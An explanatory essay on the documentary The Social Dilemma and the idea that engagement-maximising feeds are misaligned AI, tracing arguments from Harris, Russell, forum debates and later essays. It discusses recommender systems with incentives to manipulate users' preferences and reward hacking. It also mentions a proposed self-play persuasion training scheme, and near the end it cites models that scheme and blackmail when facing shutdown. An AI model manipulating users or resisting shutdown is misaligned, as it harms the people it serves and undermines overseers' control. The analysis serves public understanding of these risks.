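# The Social Dilemma and the idea of social media as humanity's first misaligned AI

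## What does The Social Dilemma say about AI?

*The Social Dilemma* is a 2020 American docudrama by Jeff Orlowski about social media and the harm it may do to its users and to public life. Most of its 94 minutes are interviews with people who built, financed or studied the large platforms. They include Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google; Tim Kendall, once Facebook's director of monetization; Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommendations; and Justin Rosenstein, a co-inventor of Facebook's like button. In between, actors play a suburban family whose teenage son, Ben, drifts into an extremist political movement through his phone. Orlowski filmed in 2018 and 2019 and showed the film at the Sundance festival in January 2020, and Netflix released it that September.

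The film is partly the work of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against manipulative design. Its founders, Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando, all appear in the film. The center's *Awareness in Action* dates the collaboration with Orlowski to 2018 and describes the film as a way to present the group's own analysis of the race for attention.

The best-documented audience figure, from Netflix's *Form 8-K* (2020), is 38 million member households in the first 28 days, which made the film Netflix's second most-watched documentary feature up to then. That was roughly one in five of Netflix's 195 million or so paid memberships. But Netflix counted a household if someone chose the title and watched at least two minutes, a definition that Netflix (2020) had given its shareholders that January. Under the older rule, someone had to watch 70 percent of a film. The figure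 therefore can't be used to tell how many people finished the film. The film's home page, The Social Dilemma's *The dilemma*, lists the 38 million households as "38M viewers". The Center for Humane Technology now cites more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries as of 2025. That could well be true, since several people can watch in one household and the film has been on Netflix for years, but the center does not explain how it got the number.

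### How a recommender system works

What the interviewees call "AI" or "the algorithm" is mostly a recommender system, software that predicts what each user will do and uses those predictions to choose and order the posts or videos that user sees. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* says a lot is known about how these systems operate, and calls it unfortunate that people often treat them as black boxes too complicated to understand.

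A platform records what its users click, like, comment on and share, and how long they look at each post. This recorded activity is called engagement, and Scientific American's *Facebook Whistleblower Testified That Company’s Algorithms Are Dangerous* describes how heavily platforms rely on it to decide what people see. A model learns from these records to predict how likely a particular user is to respond to a given post in each of these ways. An older method, collaborative filtering, looks for users with similar histories and assumes that what held their attention will hold this user's too. Me, Myself, and AI's *From Rabbit Holes to Recommendations* (2025), a podcast episode with an engineering manager at Reddit, covers the later move to deep learning and to systems based on large language models.

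The software then turns its predictions into a ranking. In a simple version, each post gets a score:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a comment counts five times as much as a like. A holiday photo with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment scores 0.15. A provocative political post with a 4 percent chance of a like and a 5 percent chance of a comment scores 0.29, so it ranks higher. Someone at the company only has to decide that a comment is worth five likes for this to happen, even if nobody there wants more provocative posts. The system then records the user's response, so its next predictions rest partly on behaviour that the earlier ranking helped to produce.

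A score of this kind is a proxy objective, a measurable target that a system optimises in place of what people actually want. A platform can log how many minutes someone spent on it last night, but not whether the evening was well spent. The proxy does little damage as long as more minutes mean a better evening, and the trouble starts when they don't. A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues something other than what the people it should serve want. Part of the dispute is whose wants count, because a feed that maximises watch time may suit the shareholders very well and the viewers badly.

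### The insiders' account

In the film (transcript in Scraps from the Loft, 2020), Harris names three goals that many technology companies share. The engagement goal is to keep people scrolling, the growth goal is to bring them back and get them to invite their friends, and the advertising goal is to make as much money as possible from ads in the meantime. For each goal, algorithms choose whatever content will raise the relevant figures. Kendall recalls people at Facebook talking about giving Mark Zuckerberg dials for this, so that he could choose to get more users in Korea one day and slightly more advertising the next. In the Science & Film interview *Director Jeff Orlowski on The Social Dilemma*, Orlowski said this degree of control was one of the things that "freaked me out the most".

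Facebook's *What ‘The Social Dilemma’ Gets Wrong* (2020) disputes the engagement goal. It says the company gave its News Feed teams no incentive to increase the time people spend, and that a 2018 change in favour of "meaningful social interactions" cut use by 50 million hours a day. Facebook was defending itself, but the 2018 change does count against the idea that it always maximised time. Facebook still has to rely on proxies, because software cannot observe whether an interaction was meaningful and must estimate it from what users do.

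Sandy Parakilas, a former operations manager at Facebook, says the data flow into systems that make better and better predictions with "almost no human supervision", and that people have "almost lost control" over these systems. This can be true even if Kendall's description of the dials is right, because a company can set the target precisely and still have little idea which posts will hit it or how those posts will affect the people who read them. Jeff Seibert, a former Twitter executive, explains that engineers give the computer a "goal state" and the computer learns for itself how to get there. Every day it becomes slightly better at picking the right posts in the right order to keep someone on the product longer, and no one really understands how it does so.

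The data scientist Cathy O'Neil comes closest to the idea of a proxy objective. O'Neil says algorithms optimise for "some definition of success", which in a business is usually profit. On fake news, O'Neil says Google has no "proxy for truth that's better than a click". Chaslot applies the same thought to YouTube, saying that its algorithm looks for the "rabbit holes" nearest to people's interests, though people assume it gives them what they really want. Chaslot adds that polarising material does very well when the measure is watch time. The film supports this with testimony and news clips, but whether ranking polarises people is a question for experiments.

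Near the start of the film, Seibert says, "Nobody, I deeply believe, ever intended any of these consequences." Rosenstein similarly says that the like button was meant to spread "positivity and love", and that the team hadn't considered that teenagers might get depressed by a lack of likes. Yet in a clip shown in the film, Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, says that the inventors exploited a weakness in human psychology, "understood this consciously", and did it anyway. Parker is talking about holding people's attention, while Seibert and Rosenstein are talking about the consequences, so together their accounts are that the companies wanted the engagement but did not foresee the harm it would do.

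The film therefore offers two diagnoses, and the interviewees move between them without remark. Seibert describes a system that reaches its target by means its makers do not understand, with results they did not want. Towards the end, though, the interviewees mostly blame the companies' incentives. Joe Toscano, a former Google consultant, says the problem is "just the business model". On that view, the software does what its owners pay for, and users are harmed as a result. Rosenstein compares people to trees and whales, which are worth more dead than alive in our economy. He says that corporations use powerful AI to pull our attention towards what they want us to see and away from what fits "our goals and our values". This is very nearly a definition of misaligned AI, except that the AI he describes pursues the corporation's goals as intended.

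Nobody in the film says "misaligned" or "alignment". The closest is the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who wants to "realign the financial incentives". The film's publicity comes a little closer, though it uses the word in its everyday sense. The Social Dilemma's *The Film* introduces the interviewees as people "working to align technology with the interests of humanity", and The Social Dilemma's *FAQ* calls the subscription model of streaming services "more aligned with our best interests" than advertising. The explicit comparison with misaligned AI comes from other sources, including a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and "The AI Dilemma", a 2023 talk by Harris and Raskin.

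The Sundance Institute's synopsis of *The Social Dilemma* advertised a film about "hidden artificial intelligence tasked with hijacking our attention". In the film, Harris says that people hear "AI" and picture the Terminator, and so miss that "AI already runs today's world right now". They wait for the moment when technology overtakes human strengths and takes their jobs. Harris thinks the earlier moment when technology "exceeds and overwhelms human weaknesses" matters more. A system can do this without being cleverer than a person, by predicting which notification will make them pick up the phone.

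Harris calls this "checkmate on humanity", but the editing exaggerates. Harris later told Kantrowitz (2020), in *‘Social Dilemma’ Star Tristan Harris Responds to Criticisms of the Film*, that the line had followed a different part of the presentation, about deepfakes, which is not in the film. Harris is also more careful about catastrophe than that line suggests. Harris says the existential threat is technology's "ability to bring out the worst in society", not the technology itself, until a society that distrusts everything can no longer repair itself. Lanier goes further and says that after another 20 years on the present course we probably "don't survive". Both describe a danger that comes from what people do to each other rather than from machines seizing power.

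### Three men at a console

In the acted scenes, by contrast, Vincent Kartheiser plays three AIs, one each for engagement, growth and advertising. They stand at a console and steer Ben, whom they see as an avatar. When Ben's calendar shows a break, they nudge him with news that a friend has joined. They auction his attention to 468 bidders and sell it to a hair wax brand for 3.262 cents. When Ben promises his mother a week without his phone, they panic and switch to "resurrection mode". They compare him with 13,694 people in his region who behave like him, and calculate a 92.3 percent chance that a notification about his ex-girlfriend and her new friend will bring him back. The notification works, and they then feed him videos from a fictional movement called the Extreme Center. Ben ends up under arrest at a rally.

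The film's makers explain in the FAQ on The Social Dilemma's website that the avatar stands for the data a platform holds on each user. Their earlier documentaries were about melting glaciers and dying coral, and in this film they again wanted to reveal something invisible and "bring the algorithms to life".

Many critics disliked the film's use of three men to play the AIs. In *‘The Social Dilemma’ Is a Half-Missed Opportunity*, Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, called it perhaps the most egregious of the film-makers' choices. Raicu pointed out that the interviewed experts explain at length that algorithms can do terrible things without ill intent and make choices very differently from humans, but the film then cuts to three men talking about nudging Ben. Raicu suspected that some viewers might not realise the men were meant to be AIs. A critic in The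 New Republic noticed that the people who designed and monetised the platforms come across as nervous, ordinary guys, which leaves a fictional algorithm as the film's only villain. Facebook also complained that the film portrays algorithms as "mad".

Some reviewers came away with the idea that the AI is malicious. Scientific American's *Big Tech, Out-of-Control Capitalism and the End of Civilization*, a broadly admiring review, refers to "evil AI algorithms", and the critic at Seven Days wrote that the AIs "scheme" for Ben's attention. This is what we would expect if Raicu's objection is right, though two reviews are a small sample.

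Much of the dialogue is a fair paraphrase of real calculations. The 13,694 similar users are collaborative filtering, the 92.3 percent is a predicted probability, and platforms do auction advertising space. The most misleading moment comes just after Ben picks up his phone again, when the growth AI asks the others whether they ever wonder if the feed is good for Ben. They say no and chuckle. A real recommender system could not have that exchange, because its score contains likes, comments and perhaps time spent, but no measure of Ben's welfare unless someone has added one. The scene shows the AI characters considering his welfare and dismissing it, whereas the insiders worry that the calculation omits it entirely.

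Kantrowitz asked Harris why the film shows three guys standing there if there is no cabal, only systems that nobody fully understands. Harris granted the point and said he was answering "as a subject in the film", not as its director. That is a fair reply about the casting, but less of an answer about the habit of describing the technology as having goals, because Harris does this too. In one of the film's interviews, he says social media "has its own goals, and it has its own means of pursuing them".

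### The runaway AI of 2017

Harris had been making much of the film's argument for years, including in *The End Game of AI* (Harris, 2017), a clip from a lecture at Stanford. He says in the clip that companies compete for attention and add AI when the competition gets fierce. YouTube picks from millions of videos the one most likely to keep a person watching, and Facebook picks the story most likely to get a like, a click or a share. Harris then makes a comparison that Orlowski did not use in the film. He likens these systems to chess and Go programs, which start with clumsy moves, improve until they beat the best human players, and never go back to losing. He argues that the platforms have pointed the same kind of system at the human mind, and that every click makes it stronger.

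Harris then asks what the goal of that AI is. In his account, Zuckerberg believes that Facebook's system is there to make the world more open and connected, but Facebook translates that into showing people whatever engages them, so the system really runs on attention. This puts a gap between the maker's purpose and the machine's target, as well as between the company and its users. For an audience that has heard of AI safety, Harris brings in the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which upends the whole world to make more of them. People work on preventing such a thing, Harris says, but it has "basically already happened" because "we already built a runaway AI" that steers the thoughts of two billion people. He says hardly anyone noticed because the companies called it a news feed. Three years later, the film left out the paperclips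 but kept the chess comparison, both in the "checkmate" line and in the investor Roger McNamee's warning that Facebook's users are playing against an AI that can anticipate their next move.

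## In what sense is an engagement-maximising feed a misaligned AI?

The paperclip maximizer in Harris's lecture is a machine with the wrong target. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, added that a feed might hit such a target by changing the people who use it. He makes the argument in about a page of the first chapter of *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), to give readers "just an inkling of the fire we're playing with". Other researchers have built on it, including Ashton and Franklin (2022) of University College London, who name it as the origin of their paper on how AI systems can manipulate preferences.

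### Changing the user

Engineers typically design content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items presented. Russell says that the solution is to make users more predictable by changing their preferences, not simply to show them things they like. A platform can then show them items they are likely to click on, and earn more. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, so an algorithm can increase click-through by making users more extreme. Russell allows that some articles might appeal only to die-hard centrists, but finds it hard to imagine what they would be. Harris made a similar point about the film's message in an interview with Goldman Sachs, saying that users are worth more when they can be turned into "predictable automatons".

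Russell compares the algorithm to "any rational entity" because it learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to maximise its reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. The mechanism alone can't establish such a large historical claim. Russell mainly uses the example to draw a lesson about more capable systems. Today's feeds "aren't particularly intelligent", he says, so "imagine what a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do". AI researchers have long assumed that more intelligence is better, and they define an intelligent machine as one whose actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. If the objective leaves out something people care about, a more intelligent machine will be better at achieving it in ways that harm them.

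The argument needs some repair, because a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but worth nothing to the platform. The platform makes money from users who reliably click on some kind of item it can supply. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, makes the more general point that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because people with strong preferences engage more than people with mild ones. Extreme political preferences may be an example, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

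Russell defines click-through in terms of the items on the screen now, so a system that maximises only this gains nothing from making someone easier to please next week. His "rational entity" must therefore be maximising total clicks over a longer period, which not every recommender system does.

### Two items, ten rounds

Suppose a feed shows one user one item per round for ten rounds. Item A has a 0.5 chance of a click each time and doesn't change the user's tastes. Item B starts with a 0.4 chance, but seeing it once gives the user a taste for that kind of thing, which raises the chance of a click to 0.8 in every later round.

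A in every round: 10 × 0.5 = 5 expected clicks

B once, then the new taste: 0.4 + (9 × 0.8) = 7.6 expected clicks

One-step optimisation picks the item most likely to get a click now. It picks A because 0.5 is higher than 0.4, and since A changes nothing, it picks A in every later round too. Long-horizon optimisation maximises total clicks over time, so it picks B, which leads to 7.6 clicks rather than 5. The only reason to pick B is that it changes the user, an effect called preference shift. With enough data, the software can learn that clicks go up after people see B, without being told to change anyone. Carroll and colleagues say that systems trained this way have "direct incentives to manipulate users".

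If B's first chance were 0.6 instead of 0.4, one-step optimisation would pick B too, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. The user would change exactly as before, but the change would be a side effect that played no part in the choice.

The three AIs in the film consider both short-term and long-term engagement. They calculate that Extreme Center videos have a 62.3 percent chance of "long-term engagement", decide that this is "not good enough to lead with", and hold back the political content until Ben is back on his phone.

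Which remedies can work depends on whether the system has an incentive to cause a shift or causes it as a side effect. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses making systems more short-sighted, so that they cannot learn from slow changes in their users. In the example, this switches the choice from B to A when B starts at 0.4, but changes nothing when B starts at 0.6. Carroll and colleagues also warn that short-sighted systems can still influence users in systematically undesirable ways.

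A company can also get long-horizon behaviour without building a long-horizon system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that engineers repeatedly retrain and tune one-step systems, and that this outer loop might itself push towards whatever long-term manipulation is most profitable. Suppose a company tests two one-step rankers, one tuned to favour A and the other B, and after a month keeps the one whose users click more. It will keep the ranker that favours B, although neither ranker looks beyond the next click. In the film, Parakilas describes companies like Facebook and Google doing this kind of testing, constantly running tiny experiments on users to find the best way to get them to do what the company wants.

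### Would noise swamp the gain?

In April 2021, Zach Freitas-Groff asked for evidence of Russell's claim in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021), a post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Freitas-Groff, who did not doubt that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users, was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. The post's argument was that making people more predictable is hard, and that any gain from it would be "swamped" by noise and by the gain from showing people what they already like.

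The worked example can test both parts of this objection. The first part concerns existing tastes. Choosing B over A loses a tenth of a click once, but any increase in the later chance of a click applies in every remaining round. Over ten rounds, B therefore comes out ahead if it raises that chance above about 0.511, rather than all the way to 0.8. Over a hundred rounds, slightly more than 0.501 is enough.

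In a later reply, zdgroff argued that changing someone probably takes prolonged exposure, and that clicks on the videos shown along the way should influence the algorithm far more than any change in behaviour afterwards. If the user has to see B eight times before it works, B yields (8 × 0.4) + (2 × 0.8) = 4.8 clicks over ten rounds, compared with 5 for A. Over a hundred rounds, B yields 76.8 and A yields 50. The objection therefore holds for a system that maximises clicks over a short period, but it is much weaker for one that maximises them over a long period, unless the change wears off.

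Noise affects whether the software can discover B's advantage. One user's clicks won't reveal a rise from 50 to 51.1 percent, but a platform can pool data from many users. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting that difference takes roughly 30,000 observations in each group, and large platforms have far more than that. This is the easiest case, though, with two items and a clean comparison. On a real platform, someone may see thousands of other items between the video that changed them and the resulting click, which makes it much harder to tell which one made the difference. Russell is worried about slow political drift, which I expect noise to hide better than almost anything else.

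Another commenter, reallyeli, offered a simpler explanation, which zdgroff also favoured. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them, and this may make them more extreme. This is the example with B at 0.6. Both this explanation and Russell's predict extreme videos in the feed and radicalised people watching them, so finding either doesn't show which explanation is right.

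To separate them, reallyeli suggested asking whether training would still favour extreme content if it did not make people's views more predictable. In the example, the answer is yes when B starts at 0.6 and no when it starts at 0.4. reallyeli also proposed an experiment in which the algorithm chooses between content that is likely to be clicked and content that is less likely to be clicked but polarises those who do click. This is the original choice between A and B, and an algorithm that consistently picked B would be hard to explain by side effects alone. But reallyeli wasn't sure that such content exists naturally.

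Some of the disagreement was about reallyeli's question of whether algorithms radicalise people "intentionally", which SamClarke said was beside the point. Training selects whichever model does best on its objective, and if changing users helps a model do well, the selected model may change them whether or not it has anything we would call a goal. reallyeli agreed to drop the word, but still wanted to know whether the change in users explains why that model does best. I think this is the right question, and it is the distinction between an incentive and a side effect.

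### Facebook's notifications

The most concrete evidence in the thread was Flodorner's point that Facebook had used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. In reinforcement learning, software learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, explain that Facebook had previously scored each notification by adding up weighted predictions, as in the ranking formula for posts. This method missed effects that appear long after a notification is sent.

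The new system chose whether to send or drop each notification. It received a reward for the person's interactions and activity on Facebook and a penalty for each notification sent. It used these to estimate the long-term value of each action, and sent the notification if sending was better by a large enough margin. Facebook retrained it every day on batches of tens of millions of records, using the responses of people exposed to it. It replaced the old system for certain types of notification, and Gauci and colleagues report "a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions".

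So by 2018 at least one large platform was using long-horizon optimisation on real people. This made Flodorner quite a bit more worried, with some sensible reservations. The system has an incentive to change people's preferences only if the information it uses about them is causally connected to those preferences, and the paper describes that information only in general terms. It is also unclear whether the system needed to plan ahead. Gauci and colleagues compare it with the old scoring system, not with a one-step system trained on the same rewards, so part of the improvement could have come from the new rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which calls Horizon the clearest public account of such a system, explains that reinforcement learning adds nothing to a one-step score if nothing about the present state helps to predict the next one.

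Software that can only send or withhold a notification might teach people to open Facebook more often, but it has little scope to change their politics. The thread therefore showed that platforms had the right kind of system for Russell's mechanism, but not that the mechanism was operating in any feed. A year later, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of unwanted influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

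### Misaligned with whom?

Even a proven preference shift would not automatically be misalignment. zdgroff gave the example of a YouTube channel that is new to someone. Showing it to them makes later clicks more likely, but they may only have learned that something they'd like exists. Ozzie Gooen, another commenter, thought the line between information and preferences was thin. Click records can't be used to tell the two apart, because the numbers for item B are the same whether B is a conspiracy channel or a series of cello lessons.

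Which option is better also depends on whether we judge by the user's tastes before or after the change. Before it, this person clicks on things like B 40 percent of the time, so ten rounds of such items are worth 4 clicks, which is worse than the 5 from A. B is much better by the tastes the person ends up with. Carroll and colleagues propose measuring this gap by taking the items a user chose and asking how engaging they would have been under the preferences the user would otherwise have had. One of their baselines is how preferences would develop if the recommendations were random. They accept that this will sometimes flag harmless changes. On ordinary engagement metrics, a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would get a perfect score as long as the person stayed engaged.

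Russell's answer, reported by Quanta Magazine in January 2020, is that machines should learn our "meta-preferences", meaning our preferences about how our preferences may be changed. On this view, a feed is misaligned with its users if it changes them in ways they would reject. Many people would be glad to have discovered the cello, but presumably far fewer would agree in advance to what happens to Ben.

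But if executives can turn a dial for more engagement, as Kendall describes, and engagement goes up, the software has done what the company asked. Justin Rosenstein, who co-invented the like button and appears in the film, now calls this a problem of economic alignment. *The Like Button Helped Social Media Put Profit Over People* (Rosenstein, 2026) distinguishes it from technical alignment, which is about the gap between what we want, what we ask for and what we get, as when someone asks for a clean house and gets one flooded with bleach. Economic alignment is about what we ask for in the first place, which is "whatever the economy rewards".

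Rosenstein puts the like button in the economic category, because "addiction is more profitable than connection". He says corporations have been "reward hacking" since the Gilded Age. AI researchers use that phrase for a system that scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, and here the score is revenue. He proposes letting the public decide what the economy should reward, through methods like participatory budgeting, which the nonprofit he founded also promotes.

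The media scholar Nick Couldry goes further in Jacobin's *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), though he is writing about the most advanced AI models, not feeds. He notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that the company was losing its ability to check models by reading their written reasoning. Yet Pachocki proposed only to pace the development of self-improving AI, arguing that OpenAI had to stay at the frontier. Couldry calls this argument a symptom of the disease of capitalism. He argues that if companies develop powerful computation almost entirely for profit and national competition, it will inevitably conflict with the broad goals of human life.

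This explains why a company might continue despite a danger, but not what caused the danger. A model that hides its reasoning doesn't benefit OpenAI's shareholders either. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) want to keep the two kinds of problem separate, though they think political and economic systems are the main influence on how companies develop and use AI.

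A feed can be misaligned even if its owner has no profit motive. A public broadcaster with no advertising or shareholders might rank its videos by watch time, assuming that people watch for longer when they are getting something worthwhile. If a conspiracy channel held their attention best, the broadcaster's software would promote it just as a commercial platform's would. The profit motive matters afterwards, because the broadcaster can stop ranking by watch time as soon as it sees the results, whereas a company that makes money from watch time has a reason to continue.

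A company, too, can choose a metric without foreseeing or wanting the results of optimising it. Quanta Magazine called YouTube's recommendations a case of misaligned AI for roughly this reason, saying that YouTube's engineers "probably didn’t intend to radicalize humanity". Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher then at Berkeley and a co-author of the paper with Carroll, told the magazine that "a lot of engineers have made mistakes" and that designers carry a heavy burden because they have to understand the consequences of the incentives they give their systems.

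Engagement may not even be a good proxy for the company's own interests. Rosenstein was writing just after Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to a $17 billion settlement in a trial over social media addiction. Meta presumably did not want that expense, however much it earned from the extra engagement.

A company cannot claim ignorance indefinitely, however. According to Quanta Magazine, computer scientists and users began noticing around 2018 that YouTube seemed to recommend increasingly extreme videos. If a company learns that its metric is harming people and keeps it anyway, the harm is no longer an unforeseen result of a badly chosen target. The technical failure has become an economic one, even if the software has not changed.

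## How did the film's argument become a warning about AI in general?

In March 2023, a few days before OpenAI released GPT-4, Harris and Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" to an audience that included people from the AI industry. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced them as the people behind *The Social Dilemma*. Harris and Raskin began with three rules. A new technology creates new responsibilities, as when mass-produced cameras made a legal right to privacy necessary. If the technology confers power, it starts a race. If the competitors don't coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, because no single competitor can stop it. Raskin said this is "really what the social dilemma was about".

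That is a selective summary of the film. The interviewees blame the software as well as the companies' incentives, but Raskin's rules cover only the incentives.

### First contact

Harris called social media the "first contact" between humanity and AI, a phrase that science fiction uses for meeting aliens. He and Raskin call a recommender system "curation AI", because it selects from what people have already made. Harris took it as given that this "fairly simple technology" had caused addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation, fake news and the breakdown of democracy, and he concluded that humanity had lost.

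He then asked why humanity lost. Social media companies had promised to give everyone a voice, connect friends and help small businesses find customers, and Harris said these benefits were real. Critics pointed to addiction, disinformation and harm to mental health, and argued about free speech and censorship. Harris thinks both sides missed the race for attention, which had produced an "engagement monster". Raskin compared tackling each problem separately to whack-a-mole. A platform that hires more fact-checkers, for instance, still has to compete with its rivals for people's attention.

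But some people did see the race, including Harris, who warned his colleagues at Google about it in a 2013 slide deck. In a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), he recalls that he sent the deck to 50 friends and that about 500 colleagues had it open at once the next day. Google kept him on as a design ethicist, but the race continued. Seven years later, millions of households heard about the race from the film.

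Harris's other explanation fits these facts better. By the time people understood the problem, too much depended on the platforms. Teenagers without a Snapchat or Instagram account were socially excluded, journalists needed Twitter, and politicians campaigned through feeds. Harris and Raskin call this entanglement. Harris asked the audience whether anyone had fixed "the misalignment problem with social media", answered "Nope", and gave entanglement as the reason.

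If entanglement is the problem, governments and companies have to set the rules before a technology spreads, when nobody yet knows what to guard against. Rosenstein's team did not foresee what the like button might do to teenagers, and a regulator at the time would probably have missed it too. Harris proposes treating new AI systems like drugs or aircraft and presuming they are unsafe until their makers show otherwise. Regulators would then not have to predict each harm, but someone would still have to decide what to test for.

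### Second contact

Harris and Raskin's "second contact" is with generative AI, or "creation AI", which produces text, images and sound instead of choosing among them. They describe the debate about it much as they describe the one about social media. Companies promise faster work, better code and scientific discoveries, while critics worry about bias, jobs and transparency. In their view, the underlying issue is a race to release systems whose abilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of them.

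Raskin explained why he expected this growth to continue. Before 2017, progress in speech recognition, computer vision or robotics did little for the other fields. The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced that year, lets engineers treat images, sound and even DNA as a kind of language, so an advance in one area can help in all of them. Raskin added that larger models suddenly acquire abilities, such as arithmetic, that their makers neither planned nor predicted.

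There would also be less time to act. By Harris's figures, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. Snapchat had just added a chatbot, and Raskin tested it by posing as a 13-year-old who was about to go away with a man 18 years older. The chatbot replied that the trip sounded like fun and did not recognise that the man was grooming a child.

With the Snapchat example, the comparison had moved far from Russell's. Russell's feed does harm by pursuing clicks too well, but nothing in Raskin's test suggests that the chatbot was pursuing anything harmful. The company had rushed out a poorly tested product. Harris made the difference explicit when he said that the new AI is "not even optimizing for anything particularly". In his account, the two contacts share the race between companies, not a badly chosen target.

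He also uses "misalignment" loosely. When he says social media had "a relatively small misalignment with society", he seems to mean that it had bad effects on society. In that sense, leaded petrol was also misaligned, even though it had no goal.

Raskin expected companies to compete to supply the chatbot in which someone confides most, just as they had competed for attention. He called this the "race to intimacy". A chatbot company that earns more when people talk for longer has the same reason to maximise engagement as a video platform. Its chatbot can also write whatever keeps a particular person talking, whereas a feed has to find a suitable video that somebody has already made.

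Raskin imagined a training method for this, which he called AlphaPersuade. Two copies of a model each receive a secret topic and try to get the other to say positive things about it. After millions of rounds, he said, the model would be more persuasive than any human, just as DeepMind's AlphaGo became better at Go by playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can work out who won. Two models that practise on each other may learn to persuade models in ways that don't work on people.

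### "Not the AGI apocalypse"

Harris told the audience that the talk was not about "the AGI apocalypse". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do any mental work a person can. Raskin described the apocalypse as a scenario in which an AI becomes smarter than humans, starts to improve itself and grants someone's wish in an unexpected way. If someone wishes to be the richest person in the world, for example, the AI kills everyone else. This is the classic story of a misaligned AI, and it is close to the paperclip maximizer that Harris had used in 2017. Raskin called the scenario "a significant and real concern" but said they were not there to discuss it.

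Even so, the talk began with the risk of extinction. Harris said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI, and compared this with boarding a plane when half its engineers give it a 10 percent chance of crashing. He repeated the comparison near the end. The figure added urgency to an argument mostly about scams, deepfakes and chatbots for children.

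Their proposals fit those nearer dangers. Harris wanted to slow the public release of large language models but not the research, and likened releasing them to testing nuclear weapons above ground. Raskin suggested that companies check who their customers are before giving them access to a model, and that a company be liable if its model leaks and does damage. These measures would help with a chatbot for teenagers but would do much less about an AI that improves itself inside a laboratory, because that danger comes from the research.

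Harris also wrongly claimed that there was "no research" on aligning AI in the longer term. Russell's *Human Compatible* had set out a research programme for it four years earlier.

### "And humanity lost"

On March 24, 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari joined Harris and Raskin in taking the argument to a wider public with a New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023). The essay doesn't mention the film, but it says, "Social media was the first contact between A.I. and humanity, and humanity lost." It calls large language models the second contact and warns that we must not lose again.

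The essay was more careful than the talk in some places. Harris had said the survey of AI researchers was about extinction, while the essay gives the broader outcome of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Raskin had said that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that whoever had more computing power would win from then on. The essay instead warned that by 2028 humans might no longer run the presidential race.

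In other ways, Harari and colleagues went further than the talk. Harris had been careful to say there that the new models did not have minds or goals of their own. The essay describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that is seizing "the master key to civilization" by learning to use language, and urges people to master AI "before it masters us". This is still not the AGI apocalypse, because people would yield to the machine's stories rather than to its force. But the essay presents AI as the opponent, while the talk had presented it mainly as something companies were racing to release.

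In the essay, Harari and colleagues also use the language of alignment, asking why we should believe that humanity can align the new forms of AI "to our benefit" when it hasn't dealt with the primitive AI behind social media. Their argument is independent of Russell's. He had worried about the intelligence of future systems, whereas they worry about our institutions, which failed to correct a simple system and now face a harder one.

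### The rogue AI returns

In November 2025, Harris described the feed in much the same terms as in 2017, when he called it a "runaway AI". He told the podcaster Steven Bartlett, in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, that "we used to call" social media humanity's first contact with "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". He slightly misremembered the 2023 talk, in which he and Raskin spoke of a misalignment problem but not of a rogue AI. "Narrow" means that the system does only one job. Harris, who also called this technology a "baby AI", said that TikTok, Twitter and Instagram all run such systems, each "just optimizing for one thing", which is to keep people scrolling.

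Harris's argument in the rest of the interview had changed more than his description of the feed. He now talked at length about AGI and about companies racing to automate AI research so that their systems could improve themselves, both of which he had set aside in 2023. In March 2026 he said in Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future* that when he worked at Google in 2013, the risks of AGI had seemed to him "more mystical" than the "runaway rogue AI" of social media. He then described models that scheme and blackmail when they learn that someone is about to shut them down. The feed, which in 2023 had been a precedent for releasing a product too early, could now also serve as a small example of an AI that escapes its makers' control.

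Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same comparison but drew a different lesson. In his June essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) writes that the first task is to solve the alignment problem, by which he means guaranteeing that AI systems act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". He writes that "social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI". Their algorithms, he says, clearly understand people's short-term preferences but exploit something in the brain that overrides their long-term ones.

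Suppose someone who has to get up at six is watching videos at midnight. They want to see the next video, but they also want to get enough sleep. When they swipe, the platform records their wish to see the next video, but it has no record of their wish to sleep unless they put the phone down. On Altman's account, the feed can be misaligned without changing anyone's preferences, because it serves one of the person's preferences at the expense of another. Russell's mechanism, by contrast, requires the feed to change what people want.

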